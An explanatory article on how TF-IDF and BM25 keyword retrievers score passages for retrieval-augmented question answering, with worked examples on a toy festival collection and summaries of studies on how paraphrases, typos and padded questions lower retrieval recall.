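# How TF-IDF and BM25 Retrieval Hold Up Under Paraphrased and Adversarial Questions

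## What do TF-IDF and BM25 compute, and what does the reader do with the result?

Open-domain question answering is the task of answering a question from a large body of text, such as Wikipedia or a company's files, without being told which page holds the answer. In a common design, called retrieve-then-read, a retriever selects a few passages from the collection based on the question, and a reader produces an answer from the question and those passages. When the reader is a large language model, as it usually is today, the design is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

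TF-IDF and BM25 are the two classic formulas for retrieving passages. Both score a passage by the words it shares with the question and give rare words more weight than common ones. Retrievers that work this way are called keyword retrievers. People phrase the same question in different words, and some write questions to make a system fail. Because a keyword retriever scores only shared words, a change of wording can change which passages reach the reader.

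A language model can answer many questions without retrieved passages. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a chapter of their textbook on language processing, explain that engineers still use retrieval because models make up facts and their weights contain nothing about private records or events after training. Saggion, Gaizauskas and colleagues point out in *Exploring the Performance of Boolean Retrieval Strategies for Open Domain Question Answering* that the reader cannot recover the answer if none of the retrieved documents contains it. They were writing about readers that could only extract text. A language model may still produce the right answer from its training, but for private or recent material it also depends on retrieving a document that contains the answer.

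### From the question to a list of candidates

A toy collection of five invented passages is enough to follow one question all the way through.

- Cannes: "The Cannes Film Festival takes place every May on the French Riviera."
- Venice: "The Venice Film Festival takes place every September on the Lido, an island near the city."
- Lions: "The Cannes Lions, a festival for the advertising trade, is held in late June."
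- Berlin: "At the Berlin festival in February the jury watches every film in competition and gives the best film a Golden Bear."
- Sundance: "Sundance gives young American directors a place to show a first film to critics, buyers and distributors."

The question is "When does the Cannes Film Festival take place?" The Cannes passage is the gold passage, the one a dataset's makers would mark as containing the evidence for the answer.

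Most of the processing happens before a question arrives. A tokeniser splits each passage into words and puts them in lower case. A stop list then removes words too common to be useful, here a, an, and, at, does, every, for, in, is, on, the, to and when. A stemmer strips endings, so "takes" becomes "take" and "directors" becomes "director". Because it follows rules about endings, it leaves irregular forms such as "held" unchanged, and "held" does not match "hold". The question goes through the same steps and becomes five words: cannes, film, festival, take, place. Their order no longer matters, which is why this representation is called a "bag of words".

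Not every system does all of this. Saggion and colleagues removed stop words and stemmed the rest when they tested the open-source search engine Lucene, but Jurafsky and Martin report that stop lists have become much less common. The weighting formulas already push the weights of frequent words towards zero, and a stop list can remove words that matter, typically reducing "to be or not to be" to "not".

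The retriever stores the result in an inverted index, which resembles the index at the back of a book. For each word, the inverted index has a postings list, which records the passages that contain the word and how many times it occurs in each.

| Word | Postings (occurrences) | Passages containing it |
|---|---|---|
| cannes | Cannes (1), Lions (1) | 2 |
| film | Cannes (1), Venice (1), Berlin (2), Sundance (1) | 4 |
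| festival | Cannes (1), Venice (1), Lions (1), Berlin (1) | 4 |
| take | Cannes (1), Venice (1) | 2 |
| place | Cannes (1), Venice (1), Sundance (1) | 3 |

To answer the question, the retriever fetches these five lists and scores only the passages on them. It can skip the rest because a passage with none of the five words would score zero. This makes the method fast on collections of many millions of passages.

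### TF-IDF

One half of the formula, inverse document frequency (IDF), goes back to Spärck Jones (1972), in *A statistical interpretation of term specificity and its application in retrieval*. In the search systems of the day, frequent words brought in many irrelevant documents, but deleting them from the requests was worse. On one test collection, 797 documents about information science, deleting them cut the highest recall the system could reach from 75 to 25 percent. So Spärck Jones kept every word and weighted it by its rarity. In a collection of 200 documents, a word found in 90 of them got a weight of 2 and a word found in three got a weight of 7. The weighting clearly improved results on all three collections in the study.

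Those whole-number weights approximate a logarithm, and the logarithm is what everyone now uses:

IDF(t) = log(N / n)

Here N is the number of passages in the collection and n is the number that contain the word t. A word that occurs in every passage gets log 1, which is zero. In *Understanding Inverse Document Frequency*, Robertson (2004) explains why it makes sense to add these weights. The fraction n/N estimates the chance that a random passage contains the word. If words occurred independently, the chance of finding several in one passage would be the product of their separate chances, and logarithms turn products into sums. The summed IDF of the matching words would then measure how unlikely the whole match is to occur by chance. Words are not independent ("film" and "festival" often occur together), and Robertson treats the assumption as a simplification. The argument also shows that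 the base of the logarithm doesn't affect the ranking.

The other half is term frequency (TF), the number of times the word occurs in the passage. Most versions dampen this count. Jurafsky and Martin use 1 + log10(count), so ten occurrences count twice as much as one, and a hundred count three times as much. The TF-IDF weight of a word in a passage is the product of the two halves. The textbook page *Tf-idf weighting* (2008) gives the simplest score, which is the sum of these weights over the words of the question.

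That sum favours long passages, which contain more words of every kind. The standard correction is cosine normalisation. It treats question and passage as lists of weights, one for each word in the vocabulary, and divides by the length of both lists:

score(q, d) = Σ w(t, q) × w(t, d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here w is the TF-IDF weight, and |q| and |d| are the square roots of the sums of the squared weights in the question and in the passage, respectively. The result lies between 0 and 1.

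### BM25

BM25 ("best match", variant 25) comes from a group at City University in London that took part in the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a series of shared tests of search systems. The group's system at the first conference took no account of how often a word occurred in a document or how long the document was, and its results were, in the group's own word, "undistinguished". The group then tried formulas that did. Robertson, Walker and colleagues (1994), in *Okapi at TREC-3*, merged two of them into BM25. In the form that textbooks now give, the score of a passage is

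score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × tf / (k1 × (1 − b + b × dl / avdl) + tf)

The sum runs over the words of the question. For each word, tf is the number of times it occurs in the passage, dl is the passage's length in words, and avdl is the average passage length in the collection. The 1994 version had further terms for repeated query words and for document length, which most later versions drop.

The constant k1 controls saturation. With k1 at 1.2 and a passage of average length, the fraction that multiplies the IDF is 0.45 for one occurrence, 0.63 for two, 0.71 for three and 0.89 for ten. Each further occurrence adds less, and the fraction never reaches 1, so a word's contribution always stays below its IDF. TF-IDF's logarithm also makes the gains shrink, but the total has no upper limit. With k1 at zero, repetition has no effect on the score.

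The constant b, between 0 and 1, controls how far the formula discounts long passages. A text may be long because the writer is wordy, in which case extra occurrences of a word mean little and the formula should discount them fully (b = 1). It may also be long because the writer has more to cover, in which case a discount is unfair (b = 0). Real collections contain both kinds of text. Robertson and colleagues mostly used values around 0.75 and reported slightly better results, though b added one more parameter to guess. That value remains common, usually with k1 between 1.2 and 2.

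### The question, scored

The scores below use k1 = 1.2, b = 0.75 and IDF = ln(N / n). After stop-word removal, the five passages have 8, 10, 8, 12 and 12 words, an average of 10.

The word "cannes" occurs in two of the five passages, so its IDF is ln(5/2) = 0.916. The Cannes passage has 8 words, so the length term is 1 − 0.75 + 0.75 × 8/10 = 0.85, and 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02. The word occurs once in this passage, which gives 1 / (1.02 + 1) = 0.495, so the word's score is 0.495 × 0.916 = 0.454. The rest of the table is calculated the same way.

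| Passage | Length | Fraction for one occurrence | cannes | film | festival | take | place | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (IDF of the word) | | | 0.916 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.916 | 0.511 | |
| Cannes | 8 | 0.495 | 0.454 | 0.110 | 0.110 | 0.454 | 0.253 | 1.381 |
| Venice | 10 | 0.455 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.416 | 0.232 | 0.852 |
| Lions | 8 | 0.495 | 0.454 | 0 | 0.110 | 0 | 0 | 0.564 |
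| Sundance | 12 | 0.420 | 0 | 0.094 | 0 | 0 | 0.215 | 0.308 |
| Berlin | 12 | 0.420 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.094 | 0 | 0 | 0.226 |

(Some rows are off by a thousandth or two because the totals come from unrounded values. "Film" occurs twice in the Berlin passage, where the fraction rises from 0.420 to 0.592.)

The gold passage scores highest, with a score margin (its score minus the competitor's) of 0.529 over the Venice passage. The Venice passage is a near-miss because it shares four of the five question words with the gold passage but gives the date of a different festival. The Sundance passage gains 0.215 from "place", even though the word has a different sense there, because the formula compares strings rather than meanings. TF-IDF with cosine normalisation ranks the passages in the same order, with scores of 0.456, 0.205, 0.154, 0.044 and 0.017.

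It is unrealistic that "take" weighs as much as "cannes" in the toy collection, where each occurs in two passages. In a collection of a million passages, "cannes" might occur in 500 and "take" in 50,000. Their IDFs would then be 7.6 and 3.0, and the name of the town would dominate the ranking.

Some versions of BM25 compute IDF as ln((N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)). The textbook page *Okapi BM25* (2008) notes that this is negative for any word found in more than half of the documents. In the festival collection, "film" would get an IDF of −1.10, so a passage would lose points for containing it. This rarely happens in large collections, and setting a minimum IDF of zero prevents it. Other versions multiply every score by k1 + 1, which doesn't change the ranking. Raw BM25 scores from different programs are therefore not comparable, even on the same text.

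### What the reader receives

The retriever passes on the k best passages, and the scores themselves usually go no further. A program pastes the passages into a prompt, adds an instruction such as "Based on these texts, answer this question:", and appends the question. The language model then generates the answer piece by piece. Jurafsky and Martin write the probability of an answer x1 … xn as

p(x1, …, xn) = Π p(xi | R(q); instruction; q; x1 … xi−1)

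where R(q) stands for the retrieved passages. The collection enters the formula only through R(q). With k = 1, the reader in the example gets the Cannes passage and can answer "May". With k = 2 it also gets a sentence of almost the same shape with "September" in it, and has to tell the two festivals apart. Readers in early neural systems such as DrQA and BERTserini, which Yang, Xie and colleagues (2019) described in *End-to-End Open-Domain Question Answering with BERTserini*, copied a stretch of text out of a passage; a language model is free to write something that no passage contains.

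With a larger k, retrieval is more likely to include the gold passage, but it also returns more text that can mislead the reader. Saggion and colleagues ran the Okapi search engine on 362 factual questions from TREC 2003. The first 20 paragraphs included a supported answer for 55.0 percent of the questions, and the first 200 for 78.2 percent. Yet their answer-extraction program had earlier done worse with 200 documents than with 20. Language models can process far more text than that program could, but someone still has to choose k.

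### How researchers measure the two halves

Recall@k is the share of gold passages that appear among the first k results. If a question has two gold passages and one of them is in the first ten results, recall@10 is 0.5. Many question-answering studies instead report the share of questions with at least one gold or answer-bearing passage in the first k results. By that measure, the same question is a full success. Saggion and colleagues call this second measure coverage, while Yang and colleagues call it recall, so "recall" in a paper can refer to either measure.

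Hit rates can also mislead because some studies count any passage that contains the answer string, and a passage can contain the word "May" without having anything to do with Cannes. In the Okapi test, accepting any string match raises the hit rate for the first 20 paragraphs from 55.0 to 69.3 percent.

Unlike recall@k, which ignores order within the first k results, nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain) gives more credit to relevant passages that rank higher. Each relevant passage in the first ten contributes its relevance grade divided by log2(rank + 1), and the total is divided by that of a perfect ranking, giving a score from 0 to 1. With a single gold passage, nDCG@10 is 1 if the passage ranks first, 0.63 if second, 0.5 if third, 0.29 if tenth and 0 if lower. Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) chose nDCG@10 as the one measure for *BEIR*, a collection of 18 retrieval datasets,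 because it takes account of rank and also works where judges have graded passages as more or less relevant.

Two further settings test the reader without the retriever. In the closed-book setting, the reader gets the question and no passage, so any right answer comes from its training. Most language models would answer the Cannes question correctly this way, so a correct "May" doesn't show that the retriever found anything. In the oracle setting, the reader gets only the gold passage, so any mistakes come from the reader. The difference between a system's accuracy in the oracle setting and with retrieved passages is a rough estimate of how much accuracy it loses to imperfect retrieval.

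### The dense alternative

A dense retriever uses a neural network to turn the question and each passage into vectors, which are lists of numbers, and ranks the passages by how well their vectors match the question's. A passage can therefore rank high without sharing any words with the question, whereas TF-IDF and BM25 would give it a score of zero.

Keyword retrieval has survived this competition partly because it needs no training examples, which many collections lack. In 2021 Thakur and colleagues found that dense retrievers often did worse than BM25 on datasets they had not been trained for. Keyword retrieval also takes little computation, since adding a passage means updating some lists, with no neural network to run. In August 2026 Jurafsky and Martin still described BM25 as a fast first pass whose best results a model that needs more computation can then put in a better order. The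 Apache Software Foundation ships BM25 with Lucene, in source code that cites the 1994 paper.

TF-IDF and BM25 also match names and codes exactly. A part number that occurs in one passage out of a million has an IDF of 13.8, against 0.7 for a word in half of them, so a question that quotes the number will almost always retrieve the right passage. The match fails if the tokeniser treats the number differently in the two texts, for example by splitting it at a hyphen in the passages but not in the question.

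## How does rewording a question change a keyword ranking?

Rewording a question changes only the list of words whose scores the retriever adds up for each passage. The passages' words and lengths stay the same, as does each word's IDF, so anyone with access to the index can calculate exactly how an edit changes the ranking.

### The score margin, word by word

Take the gold passage g and one rival r. BM25 gives each of them a sum over the words of the question. Subtracting one sum from the other leaves a sum of differences, one for each word:

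margin = score(q, g) − score(q, r) = Σ δ(t)

δ(t) = IDF(t) × (s(t, g) − s(t, r))

Here s(t, d) is the fraction that multiplies the IDF in BM25, and it is zero if passage d lacks the word. The difference δ is positive for a word that only the gold passage contains, negative for a word that only the rival contains, and zero for a word that neither contains. If both contain the word, δ is usually small and depends on how long the passages are and how often the word occurs in each. The TF-IDF score with cosine normalisation can be split word by word in the same way, with different weights. It is also divided by the length of the question vector, but this is the same for every passage and so does not change their order.

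For "When does the Cannes Film Festival take place?", the gold passage leads its two nearest rivals in the festival collection by these amounts:

| Rival | cannes | film | festival | take | place | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice | 0.454 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.037 | 0.021 | 0.529 |
| Lions | 0 | 0.110 | 0 | 0.454 | 0.253 | 0.817 |

The word "cannes" accounts for 86 percent of the gold passage's lead over the Venice passage. The other four words occur in both passages, and the gold passage scores slightly higher on each only because it is two words shorter. "Cannes" adds nothing to the gold passage's lead over the Lions passage, since both contain the word once and have the same length. Most of that lead comes from "take".

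An edit removes some words from the question and adds others:

new margin = margin − Σ δ(removed) + Σ δ(added)

The rival overtakes the gold passage when the new margin is negative, that is, when

Σ δ(removed) − Σ δ(added) > margin

A replacement counts as one removal and one addition. If the two sides are equal, the passages tie and the software's tie-breaking rule decides.

### Vocabulary mismatch

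A question loses a positive difference whenever it and the gold passage use different words for the same thing. Search researchers call this vocabulary mismatch, and *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) describes it as a fundamental challenge for retrieval. *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987) provides the classic measurements, based on the words people spontaneously choose for things in five domains. In every domain, the chance that two people favoured the same term was below 20 percent. In simulations of systems that accepted only the designer's favourite word, 80 to 90 percent of attempts failed in many common situations.

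The same four researchers had given a fuller account of their experiments in a 1983 special issue of the Bell System Technical Journal, *Human Factors and Behavioral Science*. Forty-eight secretarial and high-school students wrote instructions for correcting a marked-up text, and 24 cooks chose keywords for 188 recipes. Two people chose the same word 7 percent of the time for the five basic editing operations and 18 percent of the time for the recipes. Even a single student, given the same kind of correction twice, repeated the verb only 34 percent of the time. Cooking teachers writing for other experts agreed with one another 11 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for novices writing for novices. The best single name, chosen using the data, would have matched 15 to 36 percent of people's choices, depending on the domain and the method of estimation.

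These figures are for single words, but a question has several. In one of the 1983 experiments, students described common objects in about eight words each, and other people guessed the object from the description about 80 percent of the time. A keyword retriever only compares strings and can't understand a description as those people did. Still, a relevant passage rarely lacks all five content words of a five-word query. It is more likely to lack one or two, and the effect on its ranking depends on which ones.

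*Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis* (Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues, 1990) describes how keyword search misses relevant documents that use different words for the same thing and returns irrelevant ones that use the query's words in another sense. In its invented example, a user asks for "IDF in computer-based information look-up". One relevant document contains "access" and "retrieval" but none of the query's words, so it scores zero. An irrelevant document matches on "computer" and "information", although it uses at least one of them in another sense. The first problem removes positive differences from the margin between the gold passage and its rival, the second adds negative ones, and both can happen in the same question.

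### What each kind of edit does

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators*, Penha, Câmara and Hauff (2021) studied how people vary their wording, using search queries that crowd workers wrote after reading a short story about someone who needs information. The workers produced an average of 57.7 different queries per story, not counting spelling errors. The researchers labelled several hundred pairs of these queries by the kind of change between them. In 57 percent of the changes, only the form differed, not the meaning. The rest made the query broader or narrower, or moved to another aspect of the topic. These changes may call for different passages, so a different ranking is not necessarily a retrieval error.

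Reordering a question's words does not change the ranking if the index holds only single words. When Penha and colleagues swapped two words at random in every question, BM25's nDCG@10 stayed at 0.4795 on one test set and 0.2286 on the other. Order matters slightly if the index also holds pairs of neighbouring words, as it did in DrQA, an early neural system that used TF-IDF. Changing "the Cannes Film Festival" to "the film festival at Cannes" keeps the pair "film festival" but loses "cannes film", which only the gold passage contains. The single words still match, so the gold passage loses only part of its lead.

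Stop words matter almost as little, since their IDF is close to zero even without a stop list. Removing them from the questions lowered BM25's results in the same two tests from 0.4795 to 0.4778 and from 0.2286 to 0.2270. In *On the Robustness of Generative Information Retrieval Models*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) saw equally small changes when they matched claims and questions to Wikipedia pages. The exceptions are names made of common words, such as The Who, which a stop list can delete.

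TF-IDF and BM25 give a synonym that is missing from the passage a score of zero, just as they would a random missing word, even if its meaning is a perfect match. For example, Liu and colleagues changed "who wrote most of the declaration of independence" to "who authored most of the declaration of independence". If the gold passage contains only "wrote", the new question loses that match, but "declaration" and "independence" still match and probably carry more weight.

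A misspelt word usually matches nothing. It then adds nothing to any passage's score because its term frequency is zero, even though the version of BM25 that Lucene uses would give a word absent from the collection the highest IDF. Even a small typo therefore has the same effect as deleting the word. *Investigating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation at the Query Level* (Perçin, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses the Cannes question as its example, with typos such as "takr place" and "take plac". In the festival collection, the typo "plac" reduces the lead over the Venice passage by 0.021, while a typo in "Cannes" reduces it by 0.454, about 22 times as much. Sometimes the misspelling is itself a word, such as "canes", and can also add to a rival passage's score.

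"Take" in a question matches "takes" in a passage only if the index uses a stemmer. Without one, "take" matches nothing in the festival passages, but Venice loses almost as much score as Cannes, so the margin between them shrinks by only 0.037. The gold passage's lead over Lions, which does not contain "takes", falls by 0.454. Stemmers also create false matches, as when the widely used Porter stemmer reduces both "universe" and "university" to "univers".

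Replacing a name with an alias or a description can weaken or improve a ranking, depending on whether the new wording happens to use the gold passage's vocabulary. "The leading film festival in France" drops "cannes" and adds no new match, because the gold passage contains "French" but not "France". Its lead over the Venice passage shrinks to 0.076. "The film festival on the French Riviera" also drops the name but adds two words that occur only in the gold passage, and the lead rises to 1.669, three times what it was with the name.

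Words added to a question don't affect the ranking if no passage contains them. If a competing passage contains them but the gold passage doesn't, they raise the competitor's score, and rarer words raise it more. Repeating a word in the question usually doubles its weight, because the score is a sum over every word in the question, including repeats.

### Five versions of the festival question

The scores below use the same settings as before. In each case the person asking wants the same date.

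| Version of the question | Cannes | Venice | Lions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "When does the Cannes Film Festival take place?", in this or any other word order | 1.381 | 0.852 | 0.564 |
| The same, with "Cannse" for "Cannes" | 0.927 | 0.852 | 0.110 |
| "When is the Cannes Film Festival set to be held?" | 0.675 | 0.203 | 1.361 |
| A long padded version | 1.128 | 0.934 | 1.018 |
| "I missed Venice in September. When does the Cannes Film Festival take place?" | 1.381 | 2.315 | 0.564 |

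Rewording the question as "The Cannes Film Festival takes place when?" changes no scores. The misspelling lowers the gold Cannes passage's score by 0.454, but the passage still ranks first, 0.076 ahead of the Venice passage. It leads only because it is shorter. If b were zero, length would have no effect and the two passages would tie. If the Cannes passage were the longer one, the Venice passage would rank first.

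Perçin and colleagues give a formal version of the question: "When is the Cannes Film Festival set to be held?" The meaning is clear, but this wording ranks the Lions passage first. It drops "take" and "place" and adds "held", which occurs in the collection only in the passage about the advertising festival and raises that passage's score by 0.797. A reader given the top passage would find "late June", the date of the wrong festival. The toy collection exaggerates the effect, because "held" would be common in a real one and weigh little. Of the changes that Perçin and colleagues tested, a formal tone damaged retrieval least.

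Their padded version is a sentence of about forty words that calls the festival "an internationally renowned event that celebrates cinema", mentions actors and industry professionals, and ends with "the picturesque city of Cannes in France". The only padding that matches a passage is "city", which appears only in the Venice passage and adds 0.732 to its score. The gold passage stays ahead because the sentence names Cannes twice. If the program counted the name only once, the Venice passage would win by 0.934 to 0.675.

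The last version contains every word of the original question, so the gold passage keeps its full score. It still ranks below the Venice passage because "Venice" and "September" add 1.463 to that passage's score. The retriever scores both sentences of the question the same way, although a reader can tell that the first is background.

### The worst possible edit

Suppose someone can delete k words from a question and wants a particular rival to overtake the gold passage. Deleting the k words with the largest positive δ does the most harm, because each deletion lowers the margin by that word's δ, whatever else is in the question. Deerwester and colleagues criticized keyword retrieval for, among other faults, treating each word as independent of the others. Here, that independence means that sorting the words by δ is enough to find the most harmful set of deletions.

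However, deletion can lower the margin only to the sum of the negative δ values, which it reaches once every word with a positive δ is gone. Deleting a word with a negative δ would help the gold passage. If no word has a negative δ, deletion can at most produce a tie. All five words of the Cannes question favour the gold passage over the Venice passage, so no deletion can put Venice ahead.

Replacing a word t with a word u lowers the margin by δ(t) − δ(u). If u occurs in neither passage, the loss is δ(t), the same as for a deletion. If u occurs only in the rival, the loss is

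δ(t) + IDF(u) × s(u, r)

which is always larger. The switch to "held" is an example. Deleting "take" and "place" would have cut the lead over the Lions passage from 0.817 to 0.110, and "held" took it to −0.686. When each word has its own list of permitted substitutes, the worst edit is still easy to calculate. For every word, find the substitute with the lowest δ and work out the loss. Then replace the k words with the largest losses, leaving alone any word whose replacement would raise the margin.

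In a large collection, adding a single word to a question can be enough to move a rival passage above the gold passage, even if no words are deleted. In a million passages, an added word that occurs once in a rival of average length and nowhere else adds 6.3 to that rival's score. If "cannes" occurs in 500 of the passages, one occurrence adds only 3.5 to the score of a gold passage of the same length.

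### Many rivals

A reader that takes k passages still receives the gold passage if fewer than k rivals outscore it. To push it out, an edit has to make k margins negative at the same time, and each word contributes differently to each margin. Deleting "cannes" removes most of the lead over the Venice passage but none of the lead over the Lions passage, and deleting "take" does the reverse. Sorting by δ therefore no longer guarantees finding the worst edit, so an attacker has to try combinations or settle for a good guess.

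Rewording a question probably hurts the gold passage's ranking most when it removes the rarest question word that the passage contains. Few other passages contain that word, so removing it reduces the gold passage's lead over nearly all of them by the word's full contribution to the score. If "cannes" occurs in 500 of a million passages, a typo in it reduces the lead this way over the 999,500 passages without the word. The gold passage's rank relative to passages about other festivals then depends on "film", "festival", "take" and "place".

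The size of the collection matters for the same reason. In *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026), Yang, Han and colleagues describe retrieval as a comparison between the gold passage and its "confusers", and note that a reasonable-looking query can fail because its words match too many confusers. They built a search test on 25.6 million Wikipedia documents, partly because they thought an existing test with about 100,000 documents had too few confusers to be realistic. Apart from the effects of small shifts in IDF and average length, adding a passage to the collection can lower the gold passage's rank but cannot raise it. A wording that works on a small test collection may therefore fail on a large one.

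### Keeping the meaning

The calculation so far allows edits that change the question's meaning, which a fair test would exclude. For example, deleting "Cannes" leaves "When does the film festival take place?", and returning the Venice passage for that question is not an error. Requiring edits to preserve the meaning rules out many of the most harmful ones, because the words with the largest differences are often names and titles, which have few substitutes.

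Yadegari, Kamalloo and Rafiei (2022), in *Detecting Frozen Phrases in Open-Domain Question Answering*, measured how much of a question consists of frozen phrases. A phrase is frozen if it is likely to appear in the answer document in exactly the same words, like the song title in "Who wrote the country song I Can Only Imagine?" To find these phrases, they adapted an algorithm for aligning molecular sequences. It aligns the question with the document that answers it, scores matching words by their IDF, adds a bonus for rare word pairs, and allows small gaps, so a title still counts if the question leaves out a word.

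Researchers took 3,072 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, kept only the words that aligned with the answer document, and ran BM25 on what was left. This removed 46.3 percent of the words. The share of questions with an answer among the first 100 passages fell only from 80.7 to 78.9 percent, and the share with an answer in the first passage fell from 24.4 to 24.1 percent. Keeping only the longest unbroken string shared by question and document lowered the 100-passage figure to 59.1 percent, so the information is often in more than one place in the question. The alignment used the answer document, which no retriever has. Even so, the result suggests that BM25 needs only about half the words of a typical question, and that people could rephrase the other half freely with little effect on retrieval, provided they added no words that favour a competing passage.

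Automatic paraphrasing often changes a question's meaning. Penha and colleagues ran four paraphrasing methods on 43 test questions and judged by hand whether each result kept the meaning and was a real paraphrase. Between 37 and 63 percent passed, depending on the method. One program turned "what is dark energy" into "what is blackness energy". Some failures were harmless, since two of the methods sometimes returned the question unchanged, which also counted as invalid. But researchers who skip this check will attribute errors to the retriever that come from changes in the question's meaning.

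A question writer still has several fair ways to defeat a keyword retriever. They can describe a thing in words that the gold passage lacks instead of naming it, misspell a name so slightly that any reader would recognise it, or add a sentence of background before the unchanged question, as the version with Venice in September does.

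## How much do paraphrases, spelling errors and extra words reduce recall?

Researchers measure the effect of wording by rewording questions with known gold passages and running the same retriever on the same collection again. The result depends heavily on how they reword the questions. In the tests described here, BM25 lost between 0 and 77 percent of its score. Percentage losses are relative to the score with the original wording, so a fall in recall from 60 to 45 percent is a loss of 25 percent, or 15 points.

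### One small change per question

Penha and colleagues sorted the differences between their crowd workers' queries into six classes. Two of the classes change what the query asks for, as from "american civil war" to "number of battles in south carolina during civil war". The other four change only the form:

- paraphrasing, as from "cures for a bald spot" to "cures for baldness"
- naturality, the change between a full question and a string of keywords
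- word order
- misspelling

Paraphrasing was the most common label, at 33 percent, compared with 18 percent for naturality and 6 percent for word order. The study has no such figure for misspelling because a spelling checker had already corrected the workers' queries.

The researchers then used ten programs to make these four kinds of changes, applying each program once to every query in two test sets. TREC-DL-2019 has 43 web search queries with an average of 5.5 words. ANTIQUE has 200 questions that need more than a short fact as an answer, with an average of 10.5 words. The researchers tested seven ranking methods: BM25, a variant called RM3 that adds words from the first results to the query, and five neural models (KNRM, cKNRM, EPIC, BERT and T5) that reorder BM25's first 100 results.

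Across the seven methods, the valid rewrites lowered nDCG@10 by an average of 20.6 percent on TREC-DL-2019 and 19.2 percent on ANTIQUE. About half of the loss came from the first search. When that search used the original query and only the neural models received the rewritten one, the average loss was about 9 percent.

With the original queries, BM25 alone scored 0.480 on TREC-DL-2019 and 0.229 on ANTIQUE. The published averages for the rewritten queries understate its losses because the researchers replaced invalid rewrites with the original queries. For example, only 16 of the 43 TREC-DL-2019 queries received a valid synonym from the dictionary database WordNet, so that average includes 27 unchanged queries. The table therefore also gives the loss per changed query, the total loss divided by the number of valid rewrites.

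| Change to the query | TREC-DL-2019: BM25 score | Loss per changed query | ANTIQUE: BM25 score | Loss per changed query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring letters swapped | 0.275 | 0.205 | 0.156 | 0.073 |
| One letter replaced at random | 0.231 | 0.254 | 0.162 | 0.073 |
| One letter replaced by a nearby key | 0.244 | 0.242 | 0.161 | 0.068 |
| Shortened to a title by a neural model | 0.421 | 0.071 | 0.167 | 0.090 |
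| Translated into German and back | 0.396 | 0.155 | 0.162 | 0.144 |
| Paraphrased by a neural model | 0.472 | 0.012 | 0.220 | 0.016 |
| One synonym from word vectors | 0.353 | 0.201 | 0.176 | 0.085 |
| One synonym from WordNet | 0.349 | 0.351 | 0.179 | 0.139 |

Misspellings do the most harm in the published averages. But averaged over only the queries that were changed, WordNet synonyms hurt BM25 more than typos on both test sets, though 16 queries are too few for a precise estimate. This fits the scoring formula, in which a synonym missing from the passage adds no more to the score than a misspelt word.

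The neural paraphraser, by contrast, barely hurt retrieval. It was trained on pairs of questions such as "How do you start a bakery?" and "How can one start a bakery business?", which differ in phrasing but keep the subject word. The effect of paraphrasing on BM25 therefore ranges from almost nothing to the loss of most of its score on a query.

Typos reduced BM25's score by 43 to 52 percent on TREC-DL-2019 and by 29 to 32 percent on ANTIQUE. Penha and colleagues suggest that query length explains the difference. Each program misspelt one word in each query, which is a larger share of a five-word query than of a ten-word one.

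Liu and colleagues applied the same four classes to 2,837 questions from Natural Questions and 10,444 claims from the fact-checking dataset FEVER. They measured R-precision: if a question has R relevant Wikipedia pages, this is the share of them that appear in the first R results. For BM25, misspelling lowered it from 50.1 to 31.8 percent on FEVER and from 25.8 to 20.5 percent on Natural Questions. Synonyms lowered it to 39.5 and 22.1 percent. Removing stop words cost less than 2 percent of the score on either set, and changing the word order cost nothing. (For word order, the paper's table prints another retriever's scores in BM25's row, apparently by mistake, beside the correct change of zero.)

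In tests by Penha and colleagues, the shortened titles did worse than queries with only their stop words removed, probably because the neural model also dropped some content words.

### Padding, tone and typos

Perçin and colleagues tested longer rewrites and measured recall directly. They used 1,496 questions from Natural Questions, 1,494 from HotpotQA and 378 from BioASQ, with collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 14.9 million passages respectively. HotpotQA questions require evidence from two Wikipedia articles, and BioASQ questions are biomedical.

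For each question, GPT-4o wrote five versions with redundant information, five in a more formal tone and five that were ambiguous. A program made five more with typos in 10 percent of the words and five with typos in 25 percent. It based the typos on nearby keyboard keys and did not change stop words.

The test compared two dense retrievers, BGE-base and Contriever, with two BM25 indexes, one containing only passage text and the other with a separate title field as well. The table shows recall@5 on the original questions and the loss calculated from the average over the five versions. In BEIR's standard scoring, recall@5 is the share of gold passages that appear in the first five results.

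| Dataset and retriever | Original recall@5 (%) | Redundant words | Formal tone | Ambiguity | Typos, 10% | Typos, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, BM25, text only | 60.8 | −26% | −11% | −19% | −11% | −31% |
| HotpotQA, BM25, with titles | 58.0 | −19% | −7% | −14% | −13% | −36% |
| HotpotQA, BGE-base | 71.8 | −7% | −3% | −10% | −12% | −34% |
| HotpotQA, Contriever | 60.8 | −3% | −2% | −7% | −12% | −36% |
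| Natural Questions, BM25, text only | 35.9 | −34% | −9% | −34% | −28% | −52% |
| Natural Questions, BM25, with titles | 38.9 | −22% | −3% | −27% | −25% | −49% |
| Natural Questions, BGE-base | 64.6 | −15% | −5% | −20% | −23% | −47% |
| Natural Questions, Contriever | 58.6 | −11% | −3% | −19% | −23% | −47% |
| BioASQ, BM25, text only | 45.2 | −45% | −16% | −26% | −21% | −34% |
| BioASQ, BM25, with titles | 39.3 | −36% | −12% | −23% | −18% | −26% |
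| BioASQ, BGE-base | 36.1 | −8% | −3% | −16% | −16% | −23% |
| BioASQ, Contriever | 34.9 | −12% | −10% | −17% | −19% | −28% |

On HotpotQA, redundant words lowered the recall of the text-only BM25 index from 60.8 to 44.7 percent, and typos in a quarter of the words lowered it to 41.9 percent. On BioASQ, redundant words lowered recall more than typos did, taking the text-only index from 9 points ahead of BGE-base to 8 points behind it.

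Padding reduced BM25's recall by 19 to 45 percent and the dense retrievers' recall by 3 to 15 percent. The word "city" had the same effect in the padded Cannes question. The index with titles lost less recall on all three datasets, possibly because a padded question still contains the name of its subject, which matches both the title and the text.

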